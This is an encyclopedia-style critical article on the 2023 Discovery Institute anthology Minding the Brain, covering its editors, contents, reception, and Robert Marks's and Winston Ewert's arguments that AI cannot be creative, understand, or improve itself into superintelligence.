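# Minding the Brain (2023), the anthology on mind and machine co-edited by Robert J. Marks II

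## The book, its editors and its reception

*Minding the Brain: Models of the Mind, Information, and Empirical Science* is an anthology about the mind-body problem, the question of how the mind relates to the brain and the rest of the body. Discovery Institute Press of Seattle published it in September 2023 as a 490-page paperback. Its editors are the philosopher Angus Menuge, the software engineer Brian Krouse and the electrical engineer Robert J. Marks II. The contributors come from philosophy, neuroscience, psychology, computer science and mathematics, and all hold that the mind is more than the brain. Some also argue that there are things artificial intelligence will never do.

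Krouse had the idea for the book and eventually recruited the other two editors, Marks recalled in *Beyond the Physical*, a Mind Matters podcast panel with all three. Krouse calls himself a generalist. He has a first degree in physics and mathematics, a master's in computer science and a later one in applied mathematics with a focus on computational neuroscience, and he spent about fifteen years at the domain-name company GoDaddy. He came to the philosophy of mind as an outsider and found it full of jargon. He also found that neuroscientists and computer scientists, whose work bears on the subject, seldom discussed it with philosophers, and he wanted the book to get the two sides talking.

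Menuge chairs the philosophy department at Concordia University Wisconsin and, according to the biography in Humanize's *Is There a Difference Between “Mind” and “Brain”?*, is a past president of the Evangelical Philosophical Society. In 2018 he co-edited *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* with J.P. Moreland and Jonathan Loose, who both have chapters in the new book. In a letter to the IEEE, the professional association of electrical engineers, Marks (2026) writes that he is a Distinguished Professor at Baylor University in Texas, edited the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* from 1992 to 1997, and wrote *Non-Computable You* (2022), on what people do that AI, in his view, never will. He had also worked with contributors before, publishing a book on evolution and information with William Dembski and Winston Ewert in 2017.

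### What the book contains

In the introduction to *Minding the Brain* (2023), excerpted in Mind Matters' *An Introduction to Minding the Brain*, editors Menuge, Krouse and Marks count 23 scholars and 25 chapters, including three available only online. The publisher's blurb lists "twenty-five philosophers and scientists" instead. The table of contents supports the publisher's figure, with 25 chapter authors if one includes Krouse, whose only chapter is the introduction he wrote with the other editors.

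The book has four units, with philosophers mostly in the first two and scientists mostly in the last two, though Menuge, a philosopher, also has a chapter on information in the fourth. The first unit presents the general case against physicalism, and Menuge's "Declining Physicalism and Resurgent Alternatives" surveys the field. In the second, Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro write on substance dualism, James Madden on hylomorphism, and Douglas Axe and Bruce Gordon on idealism.

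The third unit covers neuroscience and psychology. Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon, argues in "Neuroscience and Dualism" that brain research has never given materialism much support. Cristi Cooper defends free will against the usual reading of Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity preceded the conscious decision to move. Gary Habermas collects cases of people who came close to death and later reported things that others could check.

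The fourth unit, on information, computation and quantum theory, contains most of the book's material on AI. Eric Holloway and Marks contend that evolution cannot account for human creativity, and in the next chapter Ewert treats the human mind as a sophisticated algorithm. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu argue for the claim in their chapter's title, "Mathematical Objects Are Non-Physical, So We Are Too". Dembski wrote the last chapter, on informational realism, which Mind Matters summarises as the view that the ability to exchange information is the defining feature of reality.

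### Four positions on the mind

Physicalism, which the contributors also call materialism, is the view that everything is physical, including minds, or that the physical facts fully determine everything else. On a strict version, pain is a certain state of the brain, while on a looser one there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, a relation philosophers call supervenience. Menuge illustrates supervenience in Mind Matters' *From Physicalism to Idealism* (2023) with the example that an exact physical copy of someone thinking about the Eiffel Tower must also be thinking about the Eiffel Tower. He objects that supervenience asserts a link between mind and body without explaining it.

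His main argument is a dilemma. As Menuge (2023), in *The Big Problem for Physicalism*, has it, the strict theories keep faith with physicalism but are obviously inadequate, while the relaxed ones are more promising but no longer obviously physicalist. On the Mind Matters panel he worked through the strict theories with the example of pain:

- Behaviourism equates pain with the behaviour typical of it. But people can be in pain and show nothing, or show it and feel nothing.
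- Identity theory equates pain with a brain state. But no scientific description of that state implies that there is anything it is like to be in it.
- Functionalism equates pain with a causal role, the whole pattern of what brings it on and what it brings about. But a robot could fill that role, Menuge says, and feel nothing.

A physicalist will object to the robot example. A functionalist holds that anything that filled the whole role of pain would be in pain, so anyone who stipulates a robot that fills it and feels nothing is assuming that functionalism is false. The intuition behind the example is common, and it challenges the theory without refuting it. Among the relaxed theories, Menuge targets the idea that the mind emerges from the brain and then acts back on it. He argues that anyone who holds this view has given the mind causal powers of its own and so has conceded some form of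 dualism.

Dualism is the view that mental things or properties are distinct from physical ones. Substance dualism, its best-known form, holds that the mind is a distinct kind of thing. On this view, when someone decides to raise an arm, the mind makes the decision and then moves the body. René Descartes held this view and denied that the mind has any location, which left him with the problem of how two such different things could affect each other. Augustine, also a dualist, thought the soul is in space, wholly present in every part of the body that has sensation. William Hasker, a contemporary dualist philosopher, thinks the self emerges from the brain.

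Idealists avoid the interaction problem by denying that matter exists. They hold that reality consists of minds and their contents, so a table is a bundle of ideas and a law of nature is a train of thought that God regularly has. In this version of idealism, God's mind also holds all the truths that no human being has yet thought of. Gordon's case for idealism draws on quantum mechanics. Egnor, whom Gordon has partly converted, says that matter looks more like an idea the more closely one examines it, because physicists find wave equations where they once imagined tiny balls. This is a good argument against picturing matter as tiny balls but a weaker one against matter itself, since a physicalist can take whatever the equations describe to be the physical world.

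Hylomorphism, the Aristotelian view, is the hardest of the four to pin down. On this view, a person is one substance made of matter and form, and the soul is the form. Madden (2024), in *A Philosopher Explains*, wishes there were a different word for it, because "soul" suggests a ghost. He means a living thing's readiness for its own way of life, so trees have souls too. Part of being a cat is being poised to hunt, respond to injury and look for mates. He insists that the cat itself is conscious when it does these things, not some second thing inside it.

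Madden, however, treats human reason as a special case. Modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", can appear in ink, in speech or in an electrical circuit, and to understand it is to recognise it in all of these. No physical thing is independent of its material in this way, so Madden concludes that the rule is not physical, and then that the thought which grasps it is not material either. The second conclusion needs further support, because someone might agree that modus ponens is abstract and still hold that thinking of it is something a brain does, much as a chalk triangle can represent a geometrical one. Madden relies on Aristotle's doctrine that, where there is no matter, what understands and what it understands are the same, but few people who are not already Aristotelians will accept it.

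### Algorithms and the halting problem

Readers also need the terms "algorithm" and "non-computable" to follow the chapters on AI. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that one can follow without judgement, such as long division. Every computer program is an algorithm. A problem is non-computable if no algorithm solves it in every case.

The halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no algorithm can fully solve, is to tell whether any given program will finish or run forever. This is often easy, as with a program that counts to ten and stops, or one that counts upwards with no instruction to stop. But Alan Turing's work of the 1930s shows that no single algorithm gives the right answer for all programs. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "finishes"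 and stopping at once if it is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such algorithm can exist. The proof still allows methods that work for a great many programs.

Marks, who cites Turing, thinks that understanding, creativity and felt experience are also non-algorithmic. Ewert thinks that human problem-solving is an algorithm, though a very good one. The editors put these chapters side by side. Both authors conclude that AI has limits, but their explanations are incompatible.

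### What the editors wanted

The editors write in their introduction that they do not mean to advocate any particular approach to the mind-body problem or endorse every aspect of every chapter, but that the volume develops a subset of non-materialist frameworks, with priority for several forms of dualism and idealism. Their neutrality therefore does not extend to the largest question, whether materialism is true. Readers can compare idealists with dualists but will find no physicalist reply to either. This is a legitimate way to put together an anthology, and the editors are open about it. But it weakens the publisher's blurb, which presents the claim that the mind is more than the brain as the contributors' "provocative conclusion". The editors chose the twenty-five contributors for a book of non-materialist views, so their agreement on non-materialism adds nothing to their arguments.

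Menuge told Mind Matters (2023) that the book aimed to give criticisms of materialism a fair hearing and then explain the alternatives. He suggested that some of these might serve scientists better than a materialism they had picked up without noticing. Marks said more bluntly on the panel that the book's overarching aim was to address whether people are "computers made out of meat", a question he placed in "the old war between materialism and theism". He added that he was speaking as an engineer and that the other two would probably see it differently.

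Marks's remark combines two disputes that philosophers usually treat separately. David Chalmers, probably the best-known living critic of physicalism about consciousness, argues his case without appealing to God, and Peter van Inwagen, a Christian, believes that human beings are wholly physical. A reader could accept every argument in the book, except perhaps the idealists', and remain an atheist. Still, the remark is evidence of what at least one editor thinks is at stake, and it fits the publisher's outlook.

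### The Discovery Institute

The Discovery Institute is a think tank in Seattle and the leading organisation of the intelligent design movement, whose members hold that an intelligent cause explains features of living things and the universe better than undirected processes such as natural selection. Biologists overwhelmingly reject this, and in a 2005 case about a Pennsylvania school district, a US federal court ruled that intelligent design is not science. The institute promotes the idea openly, and an advertisement for its courses in ID the Future's *Michael Egnor Reads From His New Book The Immortal Mind* promises to raise "scientists who understand that we and our universe are intelligently designed". Dembski and Axe are among the movement's best-known writers.

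Marks directs the institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the news site and podcast Mind Matters News. The center is named after a scientist whom Mind Matters called a "trailblazer in the world of intelligent design" in a December 2025 notice. On the page that carries Menuge's chapter, the center tells potential donors that it will explain the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". It thus starts from the belief that humans are exceptional, which is close to what Marks's argument about AI is supposed to establish. The publisher, the center and the sources of much of the publicity therefore have a stake in that conclusion, though this doesn't make any chapter wrong.

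### Reception

Praise for the book is easy to find, but most of it comes from people who worked on it. The main exceptions are the printed endorsements. In Mind Matters' launch notice, *The Mind is More than the Brain* (2023), Andrew Knox, an assistant professor of neurology at the University of Wisconsin, calls the book a tour de force. Gregory Chaitin, a pioneer of algorithmic information theory, gives a largely noncommittal description, calling it "a stimulating collection of contemporary perspectives on a perennial conundrum". Neither man has a chapter in the book, but publishers print endorsements to sell books and leave out unfavourable ones.

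Hasker gave another endorsement in Mind Matters' *“Minding the Brain” Tops the Amazon Charts* (2023). He is an emergent dualist, so his sympathy is unsurprising, but he accurately describes the book as offering many objections and alternatives to materialism without decisively refuting it. He also calls materialism "a deeply entrenched assumption", which is in tension with Menuge's chapter on its decline. The book topped Amazon's list of new releases in one philosophy category, which is weak evidence of high sales.

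*More Than Matter*, the one magazine review that is easy to find, ran in the Fall 2024 issue of *Salvo*, which had published an article by Marks on the limits of AI the year before. The reviewer says in her first sentence that she is an editor at Discovery Institute Press, so her verdict that the anthology makes "a powerful case" against physicalism comes from the book's own publisher. She is more informative about the book's character, reporting that the contributors argue with one another and respond to comments from expert reviewers who read the chapters before publication. She adds that even with the jargon cut back, she had to look up "supervenience".

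As of late 2026, no journal of philosophy, neuroscience, or science and religion appears to have reviewed *Minding the Brain*. Many anthologies go unreviewed, so the lack of reviews is not evidence against this one. No physicalist philosopher or sceptical neuroscientist seems to have published a detailed response to the book either, so readers can find their objections to its arguments only in the wider literature.

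The Discovery Institute's own outlets have covered the book extensively. Egnor, who wrote one of its chapters, interviewed Menuge, one of its editors, on the institute's Mind Matters podcast and told him it was the best book he had ever read on the relation of mind and brain. Pat Flynn, who hosted the panel with the three editors, called it excellent but admitted that he had not finished it. Wesley J. Smith interviewed Krouse, Menuge and Egnor on Humanize, another of the institute's podcasts, whose programme notes introduce them as "all Discovery Institute colleagues". The Mind Matters site has run some fifteen articles on the book, many of them extracts from the chapters. The institute has also shared interviews with contributors between its podcasts. *No Thinking Without a Thinker*, an episode of its intelligent design podcast ID the Future, carried one with the philosopher Mihretu Guta.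 In April 2026, two and a half years after publication, Mind Matters released a long episode on Guta's chapter about mirror neurons.

Marks has also tried to present the book's ideas to engineers. In January 2026 he answered an email from the IEEE's Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society about its distinguished lecturer programme and offered two talks. One draws on *Non-Computable You*, and the other draws on *Minding the Brain* to discuss whether mind and brain are the same. By his own list, he had already spoken on the second theme to a Christian group in Rome, at a "worldview forum" in Montana and at a residential college at Baylor. In the summary he sent with the offer, Marks cites discoveries in neuroscience, "the immortality of abstraction" and near-death experiences as evidence that the mind is more than the brain.

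## Marks's argument that minds do what no algorithm can

Marks co-wrote two parts of *Minding the Brain*: the editors' introduction and chapter 21, "Human Creativity Based on Naturalism Does Not Compute", whose first author is the programmer Eric Holloway. The chapter is about where human creativity came from, and its argument is independent of Marks's better-known one, that minds do things no algorithm can. Marks makes that argument in *Non-Computable You* and in interviews about the anthology.

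### Creativity and chance

Holloway and Marks (2024), in *Programmers*, an extract from the chapter, ask how likely it is that chance alone would produce a meaningful phrase. By their loose standard, any sequence of dictionary words is meaningful. Mind Matters' *Can Evolutionary Processes Take Credit for Human Creativity?* (2025) gives the figures. Characters come at random from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The whole universe, cut into the smallest units of space and time that physicists use, has a capacity of about 10^244 bits, which is enough for a phrase of 268 characters. Another 10^1000 universes would raise the limit only to 1,380 characters, because each extra character makes success about eight times less likely. Holloway and Marks conclude that a brain that was "a merely material product of evolutionary chance" could not be creative, so an external source must have crafted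 the brain.

The calculation applies to monkeys typing at random. Nobody thinks people write that way, and evolution isn't random in that way either, because natural selection keeps what succeeds and builds on it. Holloway and Marks reply that any search that beats blind luck needs "active information", meaning guidance from outside. Marks's example is an Easter egg hidden somewhere in Wyoming, which nobody will find unless someone calls out "warmer" and "colder". They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, by which no search method beats blind search on average over all possible problems. But living things face one particular world, in which a slightly better eye is often a small change away from the one an animal already has. Nature's regularities can supply the guidance. One can still ask why nature is regular, but that question concerns the universe rather than creativity.

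The podcast discussion of the chapter also drew on the philosopher Richard Taylor, who argued that rocks that spelled out "Welcome to Wales" by chance would convey nothing, because nobody meant anything by them. If Taylor is right, random text has no meaning at any length, so the figure of 268 characters is irrelevant.

If the chapter's argument succeeded, though, it would show that someone designed the human mind. That designer could have made the mind an algorithm, which is what Ewert thinks it is.

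### From Turing to the mind

Marks gave his other argument on the Mind Matters panel. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every computer program is an algorithm.
2. Turing showed that some things are not algorithmic.
3. Experience, understanding and creativity are among those things.
4. So no computer program will ever have them.

On a 2023 podcast where Menuge and colleagues discussed the book, Marks said that faster machines would not help. He cited the Church-Turing thesis, which he explained as meaning that Turing's imaginary computer of the 1930s could do anything a modern supercomputer does, though it might take a trillion years longer. That much is correct, since more speed won't help if no algorithm can do the task.

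The trouble is in the third premise. Turing's result concerns problems, meaning sets of questions with right answers, and neither tasting a lemon nor digesting one is a problem of this kind. No program digests lemons, but the reason has nothing to do with Turing's proof. Marks could call digestion "non-algorithmic" in the sense that running a program is not enough to bring it about, and he may well mean something similar about taste. But then "non-algorithmic" means something different in the third premise than in the second, and Turing's result no longer supports the conclusion.

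In an extract from *Non-Computable You*, Marks writes that Turing "developed computer science that shows humans are non-computable". Turing proved a limit on algorithms. To show that this limit separates people from machines, Marks would need to show that people escape it, and there is little sign that they do. For example, a beginner could write a program to search for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), but for more than two thousand years nobody could say whether the search would ever end.

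Marks also ties the future of AI to the mind-body problem. If people are "computers made out of meat", he said on the panel, then AI should be able to equal and surpass them, but if dualism is true, it cannot. Both claims are doubtful. The physicist Roger Penrose, whose *The Emperor's New Mind* Marks says influenced him greatly, thinks the mind is physical but depends on processes that no algorithm can reproduce. So a materialist need not expect AI to equal people. A dualist, meanwhile, can expect a machine with no mind to do everything a person does. Menuge's robot, which fills the whole causal role of pain but feels nothing, is an example.

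### The lemon

Marks's favourite example of a non-algorithmic experience is the taste of a lemon. You can tell someone born without a sense of taste or smell about the fruit's colour, its chemistry and the mechanics of biting, but you can't give them the sour taste. If you can't do that, Marks asked on the panel, how are you going to write an algorithm that gives the experience to a computer?

Marks is right that describing a taste doesn't produce it. Frank Jackson made the same point with his story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, and who seems to learn something when she first sees red. Her story is a serious challenge to physicalism, one that physicalists have spent forty years answering, but the challenge is about knowledge. Mary's facts and Marks's lecture on lemons are both descriptions, whereas a running program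 is a physical process, as a brain is.

To taste lemon, Marks's imagined person would presumably need working taste buds and the nerves to go with them, which are physical. The example is therefore compatible with taste being physical, and it leaves open whether a machine could have it. No one knows how to write a program that feels anything, or how to check whether a program does. That is a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI is conscious, but it is far from a proof that AI never will be.

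### The Chinese Room

Marks's argument about understanding relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment. Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with instructions for handling Chinese symbols. When people outside pass in questions, he follows the instructions and passes back answers so good that everyone takes him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of it. Computers also handle symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make them understand anything.

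Marks tells the story with filing cabinets in which Searle looks up each question and copies out the answer on the card. For large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, he replaces the cabinets with a big number-crunching machine with a handle to turn. Holloway keeps the lookup picture, calling ChatGPT "a huge library of just lookup tables" in Mind Matters' *AI Language Models* (2025). This can't be literally true. A table with an entry for every possible 100-character message, even with only 27 characters available, would need about 10^143 entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model has to compute its answers to messages that nobody has sent before, so Marks's machine is the fairer comparison.

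The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, so the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English even though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese, and that he is speaking for the other. The debate usually ends there because each side finds its own conclusion obvious. Menuge sides with Searle and adds that a computer is an aggregate of switches with no subject to do the understanding, but this won't persuade someone who thinks subjects are themselves made of smaller parts.

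A bigger problem for Marks is that Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the thought experiment works, it shows that a machine could match human performance without understanding, so it can't also show that machines will fall short of it. Searle also wasn't a dualist. He thought that brains cause minds through their biology, much as stomachs cause digestion.

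Menuge has since made a more cautious case. In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), he argues that a language model may pick up a sound rule of inference from billions of pages of text but lack insight into it. He says such insight will "likely" remain beyond these systems, whereas Marks says "never".

### Gödel, Penrose and abstract computations

Marks wrote in his 2026 letter to the IEEE that his arguments echo Penrose's. Penrose's central argument, unlike the lemon example, is about computability in the strict sense. It starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system cannot prove some true statements if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms.

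Suppose a system F can prove everything a human mathematician can. Gödel's method yields a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true. F therefore cannot prove everything the mathematician can. Since the same goes for any other system, mathematicians are not following an algorithm. Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* (2025) reports a shorter version of this argument from a conversation between Marks and Holloway.

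The weak step is "see that G is true". The mathematician has shown only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician must know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, and by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Experience also gives people little ground for confidence. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years on a system for arithmetic that looked secure to him until Bertrand Russell wrote in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Penrose replies that mathematicians find and correct such errors. They do, which is a reason to hope that their reasoning is consistent in the long run, but his argument requires them to know that it is. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind outdoes every machine or there are mathematical problems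 the mind can never solve.

Holloway has another objection to the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Most of its supporters are materialists, but Holloway argues that computations are abstract structures and that anyone who says the mind is a computation has therefore admitted that it is immaterial.

A computationalist would reply that "computation" can mean either a procedure or the carrying out of it. Baking, for example, is a physical process even though the recipe is abstract. On this view, the mind is a brain carrying out a procedure, and nothing about it is immaterial. If Holloway's reasoning were good, a spreadsheet open on a laptop would also be immaterial, and he would lose the contrast he wants between people and machines. Computationalists still have to explain what makes a physical object carry out one computation rather than another,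 and they disagree about it.

### Creativity and the Lovelace test

Marks's claim that AI will never be creative depends on a definition of creativity, which he has usually taken from Selmer Bringsjord, another contributor to the anthology. Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001, naming it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine could not originate anything. An artificial agent passes if it produces an output by a process it can repeat, not through a hardware fluke, and if neither its designer nor anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it produced that output from its architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

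Marks's version of the test is looser. On the 2023 podcast he said an AI would be creative if it did something beyond "the explanation, or the intent" of its programmers, and that no AI had done so. Read literally, the "or" makes the test easier to pass, since programs often do things their makers didn't intend. Marks has long conceded that programs can be surprising. In ID the Future's *Computer Engineer Bob Marks Discusses the Perils and Promise of AI* (2019), he gives the example of a program playing the board game Go, but he denies that this is creation.

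Trained neural networks are also a problem for the original test. Engineers write the training procedure, which then sets billions of numerical values that no one chose, and they often can't explain how those values produced a particular answer. If the test demands a detailed explanation, some networks probably pass already. A defender of Marks could say that a general explanation is enough, such as that the network learned patterns from text and applied them. But a materialist could explain a novel just as generally by saying that the novelist's brain learned from experience and applied what it learned. People would then fail the test too, unless one assumes beforehand that materialism is false.

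Marks himself now has doubts about the Lovelace test. In Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI* (2025), he talks to Georgios Mappouras, who has proposed a successor to the Turing test. Mappouras objects that someone who sets out to build a creative machine should not be surprised when it works, and that proving an output original would require checking all the training data. Marks agrees that surprise and creativity are different. Both men prefer to define creativity as producing something with a genuinely new function. Mappouras sees no way to build a machine that does this but leaves the question open, saying that if creativity is algorithmic, machines should eventually achieve it. Marks's argument requires that creativity not be algorithmic, and neither the Lovelace test nor Mappouras's replacement gives a reason to think that it isn't.

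### The unit distance problem

On the 2023 podcast, Marks said that AI "has never generated anything which is creative". Two years later, in the conversation with Holloway about language models, he said that it never would, by which he meant generating something it didn't know before. Both men also attributed chatbots' mathematical skill to software libraries that the chatbots call, and Holloway added that the solutions may be in the training data.

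On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* such pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that the same is true for even the best arrangements, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found a family of arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, however many points there are.

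Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). The proof uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. The points of Erdős's grid can be treated as members of one such system, where two points are a unit apart when their difference is a number of size 1. Earlier work counted these numbers in a fixed system. The model's proof instead uses an infinite sequence of ever larger systems, chosen so that certain ordinary primes split into more and more factors. Each factor adds choices, so the number of size-1 numbers grows exponentially, fast enough to outweigh the effects that work against it. The last step projects a bounded portion of the resulting high-dimensional lattice onto the plane. The simplified version gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10^-38, but any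 fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

The model's recorded reasoning includes the idea that the enormous complexity of these systems might be a source of counterexamples, followed by the sentence "Number fields deserve a closer look." The nine mathematicians can't tell why the model then built its sequence around the number 3 when 2 would have been slightly simpler. The Lovelace test is about this kind of gap in explanation, but the mathematicians didn't design the model, so their inability to explain the choice doesn't settle the test.

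The answer can't have been in the training data, because nobody had it, and a library of calculus routines couldn't have supplied an argument like this. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof from an AI model and quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". It doesn't look like a fluke, because *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a Google model run on the problem without internet access had a 22-page draft with the same central idea after 15 rounds of exploration. People chose the problem for the model, just as Erdős chose it for the human mathematicians.

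Marks replied within days. In Mind Matters' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math* (2026), he calls the result "jaw-dropping" and correctly notes that the exact maximum is still unknown. He then distinguishes horizontal innovation, which combines existing ideas, from vertical innovation, which takes a "flash of genius". His example of the first is Robert Kearns, who thought of a blinking eye and invented the intermittent windscreen wiper. His examples of the second are Newton's calculus, relativity, game theory and Claude Shannon's information theory. He classes the OpenAI proof as horizontal and says he will concede the point when an AI has a true flash of genius. He also describes the imported mathematics as harmonic analysis, when it was algebraic number theory.

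The distinction has some merit. The model didn't invent number fields or the infinite sequences it used, and Alon and colleagues trace the proof's main ingredients to earlier work. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* agrees that recent AI results needed no extensive new theory, and suggests that an expert in the right field would probably have found a counterexample if they had looked for one. But it also counts choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected link between subjects as forms of creativity. Marks did too seven months earlier, when he marvelled to Mappouras that people had made everything from cars to computers by recognising new uses for materials that had always been there, and new relationships among them. By that standard the proof is creative. By his new standard most mathematicians have never been creative, and a book about what Newton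 could do that AI never will would interest fewer readers than one about what the readers themselves can do.

### Model collapse and general intelligence

Marks's other evidence from 2023 is model collapse. Researchers had trained a language model on human writing, then trained each new model on the output of the one before. After a few generations the models produced what Marks called babble. He inferred that artificial general intelligence "isn't going to work". Holloway went further in 2025, saying that AI systems that train on their own output "are provably always going to go downhill", and that this proves mathematically that they aren't creative.

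Model collapse is real, but it depends on discarding the human data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that when each generation trains on the original data together with all the synthetic data generated so far, the error stays within a fixed bound in a simple mathematical model. They also found no collapse in experiments with language models. Models can even learn without human examples when there is another way to separate good output from bad. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in 2017 by playing only against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Marks himself reported the collapse researchers' conclusion that the models need fresh human input. That need concerns the supply of data, which developers can act on, and has no connection with non-computability.

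Whether AGI is possible also depends on what the term means. Marks defined it in 2023 as machine intelligence that equals human intelligence and does not merely simulate it. If equality includes felt experience, then the lemon and the Chinese Room are at least relevant, and AGI might be impossible even if a machine outperformed every person at every task. But AI companies and most researchers use the term for ability, which doesn't depend on whether a system feels anything. To show that AI will never match people in ability, Marks needs a task that people can do and machines can't. His only candidate is creativity, and in 2025 he agreed that AI could come to have "all of the intelligence of mankind" as long as nobody asked it to create.

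Marks applies the same argument to work. In 2025 he told listeners that people whose jobs are algorithmic are probably in danger, while those whose jobs need creativity or understanding probably aren't. An employer who wants a proof or a design doesn't need the machine to feel anything while producing it. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer works on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

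## Ewert's chapter: human reasoning as an algorithm, and a limit on self-improving AI

Winston Ewert did his graduate work at Baylor with Marks, but the two disagree about the mind. In his chapter, "The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm and Its Implications", Ewert treats human problem-solving as an algorithm and tries to show that this is a problem for materialists. In ID the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), a repeat of an early 2025 interview, he says he probably disagrees with many of the book's other contributors.

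Ewert starts by setting aside consciousness, such as what it is like to feel cold, to focus on problem-solving. By this he means any task that amounts to answering a question, from what two plus two is to whether the sun is likely to rise tomorrow. Ewert thinks that abstract computation can't be conscious, any more than the quadratic formula can, though he allows that a physical computer might produce consciousness as a side effect. He says Marks's case is strongest on consciousness, but he disagrees with Marks about reasoning.

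Even so, when Menuge and colleagues discussed the book in 2023, Marks praised Ewert's chapter because it "totally debunks the idea of super-duper intelligence". He can consistently accept only part of it. If no algorithm can build a better one, then AI can't improve itself into a superintelligence, whether or not people are algorithms. But Ewert also claims that people can't build an AI as capable as themselves, which follows only if people are algorithms too, and Marks denies that they are. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) blurs this difference by reporting that Ewert thinks cognition "cannot be reduced to mere algorithms", although he thinks that problem-solving can be.

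### Turning questions into halting questions

Ewert calls the halting problem "the uber task" because he thinks nearly every other intellectual task can be restated as a case of it. His main example is Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 88 is 17 plus 71. A program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first number that fails, runs forever unless the conjecture is false. So anyone who could tell whether the program stops would know whether Goldbach was right. Similarly, a program that tries every possible proof in turn will stop only if the conclusion follows from the premises.

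Goldbach's conjecture still appears to be open, though AI has settled a weaker version. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes have one factor, so they qualify, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). In 2024 the mathematician Alexander Mangerel had proved this only for sufficiently large numbers, and only by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

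Some questions fit Ewert's scheme less well. A program can't settle whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 by searching for a pair and halting, because no single pair could confirm or refute the claim. Whether a poem is good becomes a question about programs only once someone has decided what counts as a right answer. But mathematics and logic contain enough questions about whether a program halts to support an argument about limits.

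People can answer some of these questions but not others, so Ewert describes them as partial halting detectors. He takes their failures as a sign that they are algorithms, since every algorithm also fails on some cases. One of his examples is the busy beaver game, in which players look for the program of a given size that produces the largest number before it stops. Players solved it for very small programs and then, he writes, "fizzled out". In 2024 an online collaboration settled the version for simple machines with five internal states. Its members had to classify about 181 million machines, which they did mostly using small programs that each recognise one pattern of endless behaviour.

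This evidence is weak, because a mind that was more than an algorithm could also have limits. Mind Matters ran an article in 2018 on the possibility that people are "partial halting oracles", non-mechanical problem-solvers that can do more than algorithms but can't solve every case. Ewert's better argument is that those who say humans outdo algorithms are comparing people with the fairly simple algorithms that exist today, when they should consider every algorithm that could exist. In *Dr. Winston Ewert*, Mind Matters' transcript of the first half of the interview, he adds that one can always expand a halting detector by adding a pattern it missed.

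### The contrarian program

Ewert's limit on AI comes from the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, and in particular from the program that does the opposite of whatever a detector predicts about it. He calls this a contrarian program, and reasons from it as follows:

1. Every intellectual task is a halting question, including the task of building a halting detector.
2. The contrarian program shows that no detector can judge itself correctly, and the same goes for judging a more powerful detector.
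3. Building a detector requires the ability to judge whether it is correct.
4. So an algorithm can build only a less sophisticated algorithm.

Ewert (2024) draws three consequences in *Programmer*, an extract from the chapter. People will get better at building AI but will never build one that matches them. There will be no singularity, the predicted runaway in which AI builds ever more capable AI. And the human mind must have come from something more powerful than itself, which rules out natural selection. Ewert thinks that an infinite series of ever more powerful algorithms would explain nothing, so the series has to end in "a non-computational form of intelligence". In the interview he agrees that this is very suggestive of God as classical theists understand him.

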